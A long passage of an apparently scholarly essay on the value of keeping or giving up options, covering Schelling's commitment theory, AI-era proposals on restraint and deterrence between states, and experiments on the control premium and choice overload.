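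Bostrom's calculations leave out future people, and this matters most for the conservation principle. If superintelligence killed everyone, the generations that would have followed would also lose every option, and the calculations don't count that loss. In 2003 he had argued that if those generations count, even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile, provided they make extinction less likely.

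## Game theory on gaining by giving up one's own options

Rivals, sellers and hostile governments react to what a person can do, and their reactions can leave the person worse off for having an option. Omar gains from a longer menu partly because nobody reacts to it. The fish restaurant charges him the same whether or not he could have booked the steakhouse, just as a forest grows the same way whether or not its owners can clear it.

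Someone who chooses alone, knows what each option leads to, and always picks the best one cannot lose by getting another option, because she can ignore it. This reasoning relies on her old options keeping their value when the new one arrives. They may not in what game theory calls a *game*, which is any situation where each person's result also depends on what others do. The others try to predict what she will do, and an extra option can change their prediction.

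### The game of chicken

Ines and Jonas drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets a payoff of 4 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone, and 1 if both go straight and crash. The first number in each cell below is Ines's payoff.

| | Jonas swerves | Jonas goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
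| **Ines goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Ines should go straight if she knows Jonas will swerve, and swerve if she knows he will go straight. When neither knows what the other will do, the only stable pattern in which both behave alike is for each to swerve half the time, which makes them crash one time in four. Swerving and going straight are then both worth 2.5 (the average of 3 and 2 for swerving, and of 4 and 1 for going straight), so neither driver can do better by changing.

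Now suppose Ines throws her steering wheel out of the window while Jonas is watching. He can swerve and get 2 or go straight and get 1, so he swerves, and she gets 4. She has gained 1.5 by removing one of her two options. Conversely, a driver who had no steering wheel and then visibly acquired one would drop from 4 to 2.5. If both drivers throw their wheels away, they crash and get 1 each.

Jonas ends up with 2 instead of 2.5, although he can still swerve or go straight. Someone who judged his situation only by listing his options would miss this loss.

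### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling based a theory of bargaining on the idea that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom to choose (*An Essay on Bargaining*, 1956). He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

In Thomas Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

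The bet works only if the seller learns of it. Otherwise she may hold out for $19,000, and the buyer loses a house he would have bought at that price. The bet also has to be irreversible. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, so Schelling suggests betting with many people to make buying them all out too expensive. The buyer also has to bet before the seller commits to a price. If she has already bound herself to accept nothing below $19,000, his bet only prevents a sale.

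Schelling thought that union leaders use the same tactic when they stir up their members before wage talks. If the members would throw out any leader who settled for less than $2 an hour, the employer knows that the leaders cannot accept $1.60. Likewise, American diplomats may bargain more firmly over tariffs if Congress has fixed their position by law and will not meet again in time to change it. (Dieters who bet that they will keep to their diet also bind themselves, though against their own later wishes and not against an opponent.)

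He did not claim that binding oneself always helps. Some people have no way to do it. When someone does, the other side may misjudge how firm the commitment is, or the commitment may be to a position the other side cannot accept.

### Commitment in the laboratory

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports an experiment on whether people deliberately give up options. Pairs of players divided 100 points. Player A made a demand, then player B made one. If the two demands totalled 100 or less, each player got what he had asked for, and otherwise both got nothing. If A expects B to see his demand, A can ask for 99 and leave B to choose between one point and none. If A knows that B will not look, A can no longer exploit him in this way, and an equal split is the obvious solution. B therefore gains by giving up the chance to look, provided A knows he has done so.

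When A could see B's decision, fewer than 40 per cent of B players at first chose not to look, but more than 85 per cent chose not to by the end of fifteen rounds. The average across rounds was 70.7 per cent. It was 18.2 per cent when A could not see B's decision, and 11.2 per cent when B chose only after A had made his demand. Most players therefore learned to give up the information when doing so could influence A, and kept it when it could not. But they needed practice, which a government deciding whether to bind itself in a crisis does not get.

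In another experiment, players who could commit exploited their advantage less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), a proposer offered a responder part of 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Without commitment, proposers took the larger share, and responders often rejected small offers. Before the offer, some responders could visibly and irrevocably commit to refusing anything below a chosen amount. If both players cared only about money, the responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would accept the remaining 2, but most responders who could commit demanded about half.

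When both sides could bind themselves at once, they also settled close to half each, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal. Theory predicts much more conflict. In the model in Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), both sides can make binding commitments at a small cost. If these commitments never fail, either one side takes everything or conflict is very likely. The players in the laboratory may have avoided conflict because they shared an idea of a fair split, which made their commitments compatible. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the results best.

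The evidence on whether commitment prevents agreement is mixed. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a model predicting that a commitment by one side makes agreement on a shared project less likely when neither side knows the other's costs. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for players who care about more than their own payoff. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which players gained by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. All these experiments used small sums and commitments that the experimenter enforced, whereas governments have to make their commitments believable without such enforcement.

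### Trip wires and their doubtful record

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) wrote that the United States had stationed divisions in Western Europe during the Cold War mainly to demonstrate that it could not stay out of a European war. An American president who was free to choose might have abandoned an ally to avoid a nuclear war, but that would have been much harder once an invader had killed American soldiers. Schelling thought the soldiers' wives and children, who lived there too, may have been an even more persuasive commitment.

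Schelling reasoned about defence in the same way. A country that leaves its own cities unprotected reassures its enemy that it will not strike first, because its people are at the enemy's mercy. He imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. He saw no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war, though he was not quite sure that the Russians would be convinced.

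The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, but that does not show that the trip wire worked. Soviet leaders may never have wanted to invade, or American bombers might have deterred them without any soldiers in Germany. Historians would need evidence of what those leaders intended and why they held back.

Older cases are no easier to assess. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on bards who carried bullion through country where even a strong escort could not have protected it. If robbers approached, a bard threatened to wound and finally kill himself, and they usually gave way for fear of being responsible for his death. But the passage describes a general custom and gives no figures for how many bards lost their bullion or their lives.

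Schelling's Cold War examples may also not be independent tests of his theory. According to Fontaine, of the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay, American policy discussions centred on how to demonstrate the country's commitment to the "free world" when Schelling began to study bargaining in the mid-1950s. His theory answered a question that policymakers were already asking, so their policies may have inspired it. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic by design, by instinct or by accident.

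Whether policymakers followed Schelling is equally unclear. According to *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* in Military Strategy Magazine, his theories shaped American Cold War policy in subtle ways, though he later claimed that they never directly influenced it. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) is more hostile, treating his work on bargaining as typical of an American habit of replacing political insight and diplomacy with technical fixes and military force. The objection matters because each of Schelling's tactics depends on how the other side interprets it, which we cannot learn from a theory of incentives.

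### Guaranteeing that an AI will not attack

People can also gain by giving up the power to harm somebody who fears them. Schelling pointed out that a witness to a crime may want to be able to promise silence, because otherwise the criminal has a reason to kill him. He thought that a nation about to acquire a decisive weapon for surprise attack might have reason to renounce it, if it could, to keep a frightened enemy from striking first.

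Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to AI. They consider the possibility that the United States will build AI that lets it impose its will on every other country indefinitely. They doubt this is technically feasible, but an enemy that thought it was might start a war to prevent it. The United States could therefore benefit from showing that it would never use such AI to threaten another country's survival.

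Public promises are unlikely to be enough. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if breaking it would hurt the government at least as much as domination would benefit it. That benefit might be enormous, and a country that dominated the world might care little about its reputation. Spending a lot of money in advance to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive government would gladly pay to be left alone until its AI was ready.

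Rivals may also believe that a government is peaceful now but might turn aggressive by the time it has the AI. In the model, they hold back only if the chance of this is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, they attack when the chance is above 10 per cent.

The strongest form of reassurance that Patell and Guest discuss is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that would leave the United States unable to threaten others' survival even if it wanted to. It might, for example, build only AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities or that refused to use them no matter who gave the order. This would be foreclosure in the strict sense, but nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to be sure that there were no secret systems in hidden data centres and that nobody had retrained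 the known ones to obey. Even a harmless system could help scientists invent something that others could turn into a weapon.

A guarantee about today's systems would also achieve little if they could help build unrestricted successors, so each system would have to refuse to help develop any new one that lacked the same guarantee. The measure, though meant to prevent war, would then produce lock-in. Patell and Guest warn that it would suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider essential for correcting dangerous mistakes. The same technology could also entrench badly or maliciously chosen principles.

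Even a principle that looks sound today could turn out badly. Patell and Guest suggest AI systems should respect the sovereignty of states. If nobody could ever revise that rule, the systems might have to refuse to help stop a government massacring its own people.

Some of their other proposals would be easier to undo. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, knowing that its hosts could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone. Rivals may also need reassurance only until they catch up or the balance of power changes in some other way. Patell and Guest argue that governments should compare restraint with other ways to prevent such a war, without claiming that it is the best one.

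### Races to commit first

If binding oneself first is an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where an offer becomes final once signed. Both may sign incompatible offers before the other's letter arrives, leaving them without a deal that both would have preferred. He also argues that a bargainer who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because nothing he might learn can stop him from committing.

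Writers on AI safety worry about such *commitment races* between AI systems. Two programs negotiating for their owners might bind themselves within a fraction of a second. Developers who expected this would have a reason to build in the commitment before they knew anything about the other side.

In Chicken, both drivers can end up worse off if each is able to throw away the steering wheel. Suppose that Ines and Jonas each decide whether to do so before seeing what the other has done, and let *q* be the chance that Jonas throws his away. If Ines throws hers away, she gets 4 − 3*q* on average. If she keeps it, she gets 2 when he has thrown his away and 2.5 when he hasn't, or 2.5 − 0.5*q* on average. Throwing it away is better for her as long as *q* is below 0.6. If both drivers reason in this way, each throws the wheel away 60 per cent of the time. Each then gets 2.2 on average and they crash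 40 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 and 25 per cent if both always kept their wheels.

A race to give up options can also continue after the first move. In 1957 Japanese railway strikers sat down on the tracks to stop the trains. Schelling suggests that a driver could set his train to move slowly forward and climb down from the cab, so that only the strikers could prevent a disaster. They could defeat him by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they told him before he got off.

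It is unclear how far real bargainers take this danger into account. Chlaß and Miettinen report that in a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew the proposer's commitment. In Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, the habit of asking for half prevented most collisions. AI systems that learned from human bargaining might also ask for half, but systems designed to win might not.

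### Deterrence by sabotage

A prominent proposal for AI relies on threats instead of reassurance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat works only if each state's projects remain vulnerable, as cities must in Schelling's account of nuclear deterrence. A state that could hide its data centres or make them impregnable would have a reason to do so, but it would have to give up that option to keep the arrangement stable.

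Critics question the assumptions behind the proposal. Patell and Guest cite researchers who think AI is unlikely to give any country a decisive advantage, because the country would also need to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. They count Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider a preventive war most likely, whereas Burdette and colleagues think it improbable. In a later article, Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores that states could build trust by showing restraint.

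On Schelling's account, a threat is a commitment to do something that one would rather not do when the time comes, so it works only if the other side believes that one will do it. A government might hesitate to bomb a data centre because doing so could start a war. The threat also needs a clear trigger, and it is harder to tell when training an AI model becomes a bid for dominance than to recognise a nuclear attack.

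### Who gains and who stays bound

All these gains come from what somebody else does. If Jonas is looking at his phone when Ines throws out her steering wheel, she has only made a crash more likely. Someone who thinks options matter only for what they lead to can therefore explain every case, because giving up an option helps when it changes the other side's behaviour for the better.

This supports the instrumental view but does not prove it. Carter could say that Ines lost something valuable when she lost the ability to swerve, but that winning was worth more. We can't tell from the payoffs whether this is right, because they are supposed to include everything the drivers care about. If Ines valued being able to swerve for its own sake, going straight without a steering wheel would be worth a little less than 4 to her. The players who were slow to give up information in Poulsen and Roos's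 experiment might have disliked losing an option, or they might not have understood the game yet.

The entitlement claim is harder to set aside, because Ines throws away only her own steering wheel, while a government that binds its country for a century also binds people who had no say. Suppose a guarantee built into AI systems prevents a war in 2035. People alive then benefit, and so do descendants who would otherwise never have been born. By 2100 the rival may have become an ally, but the systems would still enforce the guarantee against both countries' wishes, as automated militaries enforce a treaty in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example.

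Letting the commitment expire is a flawed remedy because, as Patell and Guest point out, a government could wait until it got back whatever it had pledged and then attack immediately. If rivals expect this, they have a reason to attack before the commitment ends. A longer commitment reassures rivals more, but it also makes later generations give up more for a bargain they did not make.

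## Experiments on whether people pay to keep a choice

We can't tell from Ines's payoffs whether she would miss being able to swerve, but experimenters can test for such a preference more directly. They offer people a decision that would turn out just as well if somebody else made it, and see whether people will pay to make it themselves. Someone who cared only about the result would pay nothing.

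### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. According to a draft of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, looked at each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right, before learning about the bets. They then made ten choices between winning $20 if they answered one question correctly and winning $20 if their partner answered another correctly. The screen showed them their own estimates, so anyone who only wanted the money could pick the option with the higher estimate.

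If participants had always chosen the bet they thought more likely to win, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, which is more than half because people were overconfident. They actually bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of the money they could expect from the bets.

People varied widely around that average. On the stricter of the draft's two ways of interpreting the choices, 45 of the 69 participants who followed a consistent rule gave up nothing for control. Another 18 paid for it, about $3 a bet on average, and six paid to avoid it. Of the 45, 26 faced two equal chances at least once, and 19 of those always bet on themselves when the chances were equal, preferring control when they gave up nothing to have it.

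People may also have avoided betting on their partner because they knew less about their partner than about themselves. To test this, the experimenters told some participants their partner's score on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had got the partner's question right. The average premium per person did not fall. But across all the choices in this group, people bet on themselves hardly more often than their estimates implied, partly because a few kept betting on the partner against their own estimates. So a dislike of vague odds may explain some of the effect.

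These participants were paying to have their earnings depend on themselves, not for more options, since they had the same two bets whichever they picked. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them. But the project they decided on also affected other people, so some of them may have enjoyed having power.

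### Turning down a better chooser

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, asked who should choose between the same two options. Fifty people in London repeatedly picked one of two coloured shapes. In one half of the experiment, they won £10 for the right shape and nothing for the wrong one. In the other half, they lost £10 for the wrong shape and nothing for the right one. The experimenters told participants to look for a rule, if there was one. There was no rule, so on average participants were right half the time, and choosing for themselves was worth £5 when they could win.

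Participants could later hand each choice to a computer algorithm, after seeing how often it was right and what it cost. A free algorithm that was right 80 per cent of the time was worth £8 on average, so it was better than choosing for oneself, but one that was right 90 per cent of the time and cost £5 was not. Half the algorithms were worth using, but participants used only 29 per cent of all those offered. They turned down nearly half of those worth using and accepted about 5 per cent of the others.

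On average, an algorithm had to be worth £8.15 before people were as likely to let it choose for them as to refuse it, which is £3.15 more than they could expect from choosing themselves. This premium falls to £2.50 after allowing for their belief that they were right 57 per cent of the time. For choices between possible losses the premium was £3.53, and the difference between wins and losses was not statistically significant, although one might expect people to hand over choices about losses to avoid blaming themselves afterwards.

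Participants could already see the pair of shapes when they decided whether to delegate, so a person with a hunch about that pair had a reason to keep the choice. A single estimate of her overall accuracy would not reflect that hunch. Hunches could explain some of the refusals to delegate, but probably not why the mistakes were so one-sided.

The stakes were also small. The refusals cost about 70 pence per choice, but the experimenters paid out only the average of ten choices picked at random, so each person lost roughly 70 pence over the whole session.

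Bobadilla-Suarez and his colleagues think participants knew what they were giving up, because they estimated fairly accurately how often they had delegated well. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because someone can know that she decides badly about a quarter of the time without knowing on which occasions or how much it costs her.

The participants were in effect refusing to delegate to a simple kind of AI. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that such people want to be the author of a result. It cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly affect the prediction. If people do want authorship, a designer could satisfy their taste for control with a slider that changes almost nothing and gives them hardly any more options. In *The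 Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde worry instead that people who value choosing might reject a recommendation even when they like the alternatives less. The 2016 and 2017 studies used simple algorithms, and people may treat today's AI systems differently.

### Choosing between equally good options

The most careful test is in *Choosing (not) to choose* by Freundt, Herz and Kopp (June 2026). Each participant made ten choices between a fixed lottery and one whose top prize changed from round to round. The experimenters used these choices to estimate the top prize that would make that person like both lotteries equally. Participants then decided whether to choose between those two lotteries themselves, at various prices, or let a stranger choose. The stranger earned the same either way. Since participants liked both lotteries equally, choosing could not get them a better result.

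Of 1,422 people online, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing, and 27.1 per cent would pay to have a stranger choose. Those who wanted to choose would pay an average of 14 per cent of the lottery's value, and those who wanted the stranger to choose would pay 9 per cent. The net average across all participants was 5 per cent in favour of choosing. It was 5.6 per cent among the roughly half who made highly consistent choices, so errors in finding two lotteries of equal value do not seem to explain the result. A repeat with university students in a laboratory gave similar results. However, each lottery was worth little more than a pound, so most people were paying pennies.

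In another version, a coin toss replaced the stranger. The average premium fell by half, but 46.7 per cent of participants would still pay to choose. People may therefore pay partly to stop another person from deciding for them. That fits the argument from respect, on which the official who closed nine apprenticeships wronged Nora but a flood that closed them would not have. Freundt and her co-authors note that the rest of the premium may come from a dislike of leaving things to chance, which their experiment cannot separate from a taste for choosing.

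Meemann found in *On the economic value of decision rights* that the value people put on deciding depended on the stakes, the risk, and whether they stood to win or lose. Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux have reported aversion to larger menus, so valuing the right to decide does not necessarily mean wanting more options.

### Doors that close

In a 2004 study by Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely, players of a computer game had a limited number of clicks to open doors and collect the money behind them. In one version, a door shrank while the player was elsewhere and vanished if neglected for too long. Players used clicks to keep doors open even when they had little interest in what was behind them, and so earned less. They kept doing this when they knew what the doors paid and after they had gained experience.

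Shin and Ariely's study is the closest experimental parallel to foreclosure, but it is hard to cite in favour of conserving options. Their last experiment suggested that players were motivated more by an aversion to loss than by a desire for flexibility. People who dislike losing an option may not mind never having had it. A generation with the same habit would work hard to save options that were visibly disappearing and neglect those that nobody had developed yet, even though the undeveloped ones might be more useful to its successors.

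### Schools and hospitals

People who choose a school or a surgeon have far more at stake than a few pounds. Over the past few decades, several governments have let people choose among public services, and supporters said this was good in itself as well as a way to improve the services. Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, found that academic assessments had focused overwhelmingly on results such as death rates, exam performance and segregation. Relatively few studies had looked at whether people valued having the choice itself.

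He imagines two worlds to show what such a study would have to isolate. In one, families choose their children's schools. In the other, an all-knowing planner gives every child the school the family would have chosen, without asking. The children attend the same schools in both worlds, so any difference in how good the worlds are must come from the choosing. No real government can act as that planner, so researchers who compare places with and without school choice cannot easily tell whether parents are happier because they chose or because their children go to better schools.

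The little evidence he cites is mixed. Some parents enjoy school open days, and people who feel that others control their lives tend to be less happy. But choosing a school brings Gerald Dworkin's burdens of effort and responsibility, and it forces parents to trade a good location against good results. The psychological research is also about whether people feel in control, and parents who feel that the authorities are forcing them to choose may feel less in control than before. Willingness to pay for a choice between two lotteries is weak evidence of whether these parents gain overall.

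### From preference to value

If the laboratory results hold everywhere, and most people would pay a little to choose, whether choosing is valuable still depends on what makes anything valuable to a person. Bhattacharya describes two common views on which this depends on people's minds. On the first, people are better off when they get what they want, so their willingness to pay is direct evidence that choosing is valuable to them. A stricter version counts only what they would want if they understood all the relevant facts, and some participants might stop paying if they saw the total cost. On the second view, people are better off when they feel better, so what they pay matters only as evidence of how they feel.

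People may pay for choices that do not make them feel any better about the result. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), people with a choice were more satisfied with what they won than people without one, but having a choice made no difference to their satisfaction with losses. Yet the London participants paid just as readily to choose when they could only lose. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

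Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest several origins for people's preference for keeping a choice. What we choose ourselves usually suits us better than what others choose for us, so keeping the decision is a good rule of thumb, though it sometimes fails. People also learn more from results they brought about themselves. A critic who thinks options matter only for the outcomes they enable can accept both explanations and say that the participants were following a generally useful habit that didn't help them in the laboratory.

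But a taste can outlive its usefulness and still be worth satisfying. People probably like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, and they still enjoy artificially sweetened drinks. Owens and colleagues make the related point that someone who loses money because she overrates herself has clearly made a mistake, but it is much less clear that someone who knowingly pays for control is worse off. The critic can reply that the pleasure of choosing is itself an outcome, so the choice was valuable for what it led to. The amount people pay can't settle this, because someone who values choosing in itself may pay as much as someone who enjoys the feeling of it.

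Carter's view also does not depend on what people would pay. He values even options that a person never thinks about, so he would not have to give up his claim if every participant had refused to pay. Anyone who treats the majority's payments as evidence that choosing is good for them should also accept that choosing is bad for the 27 per cent who paid to avoid it. A generation will contain both kinds of people, so leaving successors a choice that they can hand to someone else would suit more of them than forcing them all to decide.

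Participants in these experiments also paid only to keep choices for themselves. Giving up money so that a stranger could choose would be much closer to what the conservation principle requires. An experimenter could test whether people would do this, for instance by letting them pay for a later participant to choose between two lotteries she likes equally instead of being assigned one. Even then, the stranger would be alive and able to say what she wanted, unlike people born in two hundred years.

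A taste for control could even make people worse at preserving options for later generations. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening in which people in charge could delegate a decision to an agent. They kept the decision too often, which frequently left both them and the agent worse off. Founders who enjoy deciding may also write rules for their grandchildren instead of leaving the decision to them, even if the grandchildren would have paid a lot to make it themselves.

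## Experiments on having too many options

People who will pay to make a choice themselves may still fare badly when choosing from a long list. Psychologists use the term *choice overload* for cases where adding options makes people less motivated to choose, less satisfied with their choice, or worse at choosing. If overload is common, the instrumental case for conserving options is weaker than it seems, and successors might even be grateful for a shorter list.

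The idea goes back at least to Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, who thought that a creature facing two equally tempting options would put off choosing, like a donkey between two piles of hay. This idea conflicts with the economists' assumption that an extra option cannot hurt. In Kreps's model, Omar's longer restaurant menu could only help him, because the model leaves out the effort of reading it.

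### Jam, chocolates and essays

The modern debate began in 2000 with three studies by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, describes one of them, in which a tasting table in an upscale grocery store offered sometimes 6 exotic jams and sometimes 24. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The table with 24 jams attracted more shoppers, but only 3 per cent of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw 6.

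Iyengar and Lepper concluded that too many options had reduced the shoppers' motivation to choose. But a shopper who leaves without jam keeps her money, so the result doesn't show that she was worse off.

The chocolate study comes closer to showing harm. People chose from either 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those who had 30 enjoyed the choice more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had chosen from 6. At the end, participants could take a box of chocolates or money as payment. Of those who had chosen from 6 chocolates, 48 per cent took the box, but only 12 per cent of those who had chosen from 30 did.

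In the essay study, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. This result is the most relevant to successors because it concerns what people achieved with the option they picked. A later study of American workplace pensions found that the more plans a company offered, the fewer employees joined any. But the study didn't assign plans at random, so companies that offer many plans may differ from the rest in other ways.

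Iyengar and Lepper used exotic products because shoppers who knew the jams could have looked for their favourite and ignored the rest. Finding a favourite is also one of the main reasons to want a large selection, so the jam and chocolate studies show how a long list affects people who do not yet know what they like.

### Failed replications and an average near zero

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 participants, about twice the original 249, and the larger display did no harm. Rainer Greifeneder found no difference between small and large selections of exotic chocolates in the laboratory, and an attempt to reproduce the effect with jelly beans also failed. Scheibehenne and colleagues ran closely matched experiments in Germany and the United States, in case Germans shop differently from Americans, and the results did not differ.

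They then combined all the experiments they could find in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, who chose among options such as wines, dating partners, charities and mutual funds. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. Sixteen of the 29 papers had not appeared in a journal, which matters because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

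The meta-analysis reports each result as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how widely individuals typically vary. A positive number means overload, and a negative one means that people did better with more options. The original jam study had a *d* of 0.77, which is large. The average across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

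An average effect near zero could mean that menu size hardly matters, or that larger menus help in some situations and harm in others. The results varied more than chance would explain, and the estimated standard deviation of the true effect across situations is about 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one situation in six produces an overload effect above 0.37, and about one in six produces a benefit above 0.33.

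The results may vary less than they appear to. When Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed near zero and most of the unexplained variation disappeared. They took this as a hint that a few studies with large effects in both directions account for most of the variation. But removing extremes always makes the remaining results look more alike, so we can't tell from this check whether those studies were flukes or reflected situations where menu size really matters.

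Published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones, by about 0.27, and the effect shrank from year to year. One would expect both patterns if journals publish a surprising finding first and less striking attempts to repeat it only later. Whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no difference, and the size of the large menu had no consistent effect.

If having many options generally put people off buying, shops could sell more by stocking fewer products. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that this has sometimes worked, but in many cases cutting the range reduced sales or left them unchanged. Supermarkets that offer thousands of products are therefore not obviously making a mistake, though sales figures don't measure whether customers were happy with what they bought.

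### Correcting for missing studies

Even a careful search will miss experiments that researchers abandoned and never wrote up. In *p-Curve and Effect Size*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) proposed a way to correct for this using only statistically significant results. Their method relies on *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

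If there is no effect, the significant *p*-values will usually be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If there is one, more of them will be close to 0, especially if the effect is large. A researcher can therefore estimate the effect size by finding the one that best fits the distribution of significant *p*-values, without needing the failed experiments.

When Simonsohn and his colleagues reanalysed the choice overload meta-analysis in this way, they reached the opposite conclusion from the one existing tools gave. The two conclusions may not conflict, because the method estimates the average effect only among studies with significant results. In one of their examples, half of all studies examine an effect of 0.6 and half an effect of 0.2, with samples of 20. The larger effect comes out significant 45 per cent of the time and the smaller one 9 per cent, so there are about five significant studies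 of the larger effect for each one of the smaller. The average effect is therefore about 0.54 among the significant studies, compared with 0.4 among all studies.

If long menus harm people in some situations and help them in others, the average overload effect could be large among the studies that detected it but close to zero across all studies. Someone deciding how many options to offer needs to know which situation she is in, and she can't learn that from either average.

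The statistics are also in dispute. In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) advise researchers to stop using a related set of tests, also called p-curve, meant to show whether a group of studies contains real evidence. One fault they prove is that stronger evidence can sometimes make the result less favourable. They also found that 84 per cent of the p-curve analyses in 186 papers reported evidence of a real effect, while about 4 per cent reported a lack of it.

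Their criticism does not directly refute the reanalysis of choice overload, which used the method for estimating effect sizes instead of these tests. They refer readers to a 2016 critique of that method by McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen. But the tests and the estimation method both discard every non-significant result, so they depend on the significant ones being trustworthy. If researchers adjusted their analyses until a *p*-value fell just below 0.05, the remaining results will be misleading.

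### Which menus overwhelm people

In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman published a meta-analysis of 99 experiments on choice overload. According to *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2026), Chernev and his colleagues identified four circumstances that make overload more likely. The decision may be hard, for example because time is short. The options may be difficult to compare. People may be unsure of their preferences, such as how much weight to give price and quality. Or they may not be committed to choosing anything, like a shopper who stops at a tasting table on her way to buy milk.

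Several experiments in the 2010 meta-analysis varied one of these circumstances and kept the others the same. Chernev compared people who had an ideal chocolate in mind with people who didn't. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber varied how many features people had to compare, and Inbar and colleagues varied the time pressure. The table gives Cohen's *d* for the larger menu, and a positive number again means overload.

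| Choice | Easier version | Effect | Harder version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Ideal in mind | −0.36 | No ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | 1 feature | −0.12 | 6 features | 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 MP3 players | 4 features | −0.28 | 9 features | 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

These experiments were small, with at most 80 people in a condition and only 21 in each of the time-pressure conditions, so the exact figures are unreliable. But in every row, the same increase in options did considerable harm when the options were hard to compare and little or no harm when they were easy to compare. Scheibehenne and colleagues found across their whole collection that people with expertise or clear preferences benefited from having more options.

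Sorting the options can also make comparison easier. Barbara Kahn and Brian Wansink offered people 6 or 24 kinds of jelly bean. When the display was organised, people ate more from the larger selection, with effects between −0.82 and −1.89 in three experiments (negative values favour the larger selection). When it was disorganised, the number of kinds made no significant difference. Eating more jelly beans is weak evidence that someone is better off, but the results show that the effect of adding options can depend on how they are arranged.

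It is easier to make people feel overwhelmed than to make them choose badly. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), researchers showed people sets of mugs and asked which they liked best. People reported much more overload and confusion with 24 mugs than with 4. This design can detect those feelings, but a confused person may still choose a mug she likes. The people who chose from 30 chocolates also reported both frustration and enjoyment.

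### A more sensitive test

Dean and colleagues think that most earlier experiments were poor at detecting overload. A typical experiment compares how often people keep a default, such as buying no jam, when offered a small menu and a large one. The experimenters report overload only if people keep the default more often with the large menu. But without overload, people should keep the default much less often with the large menu, because it is more likely to include something they want.

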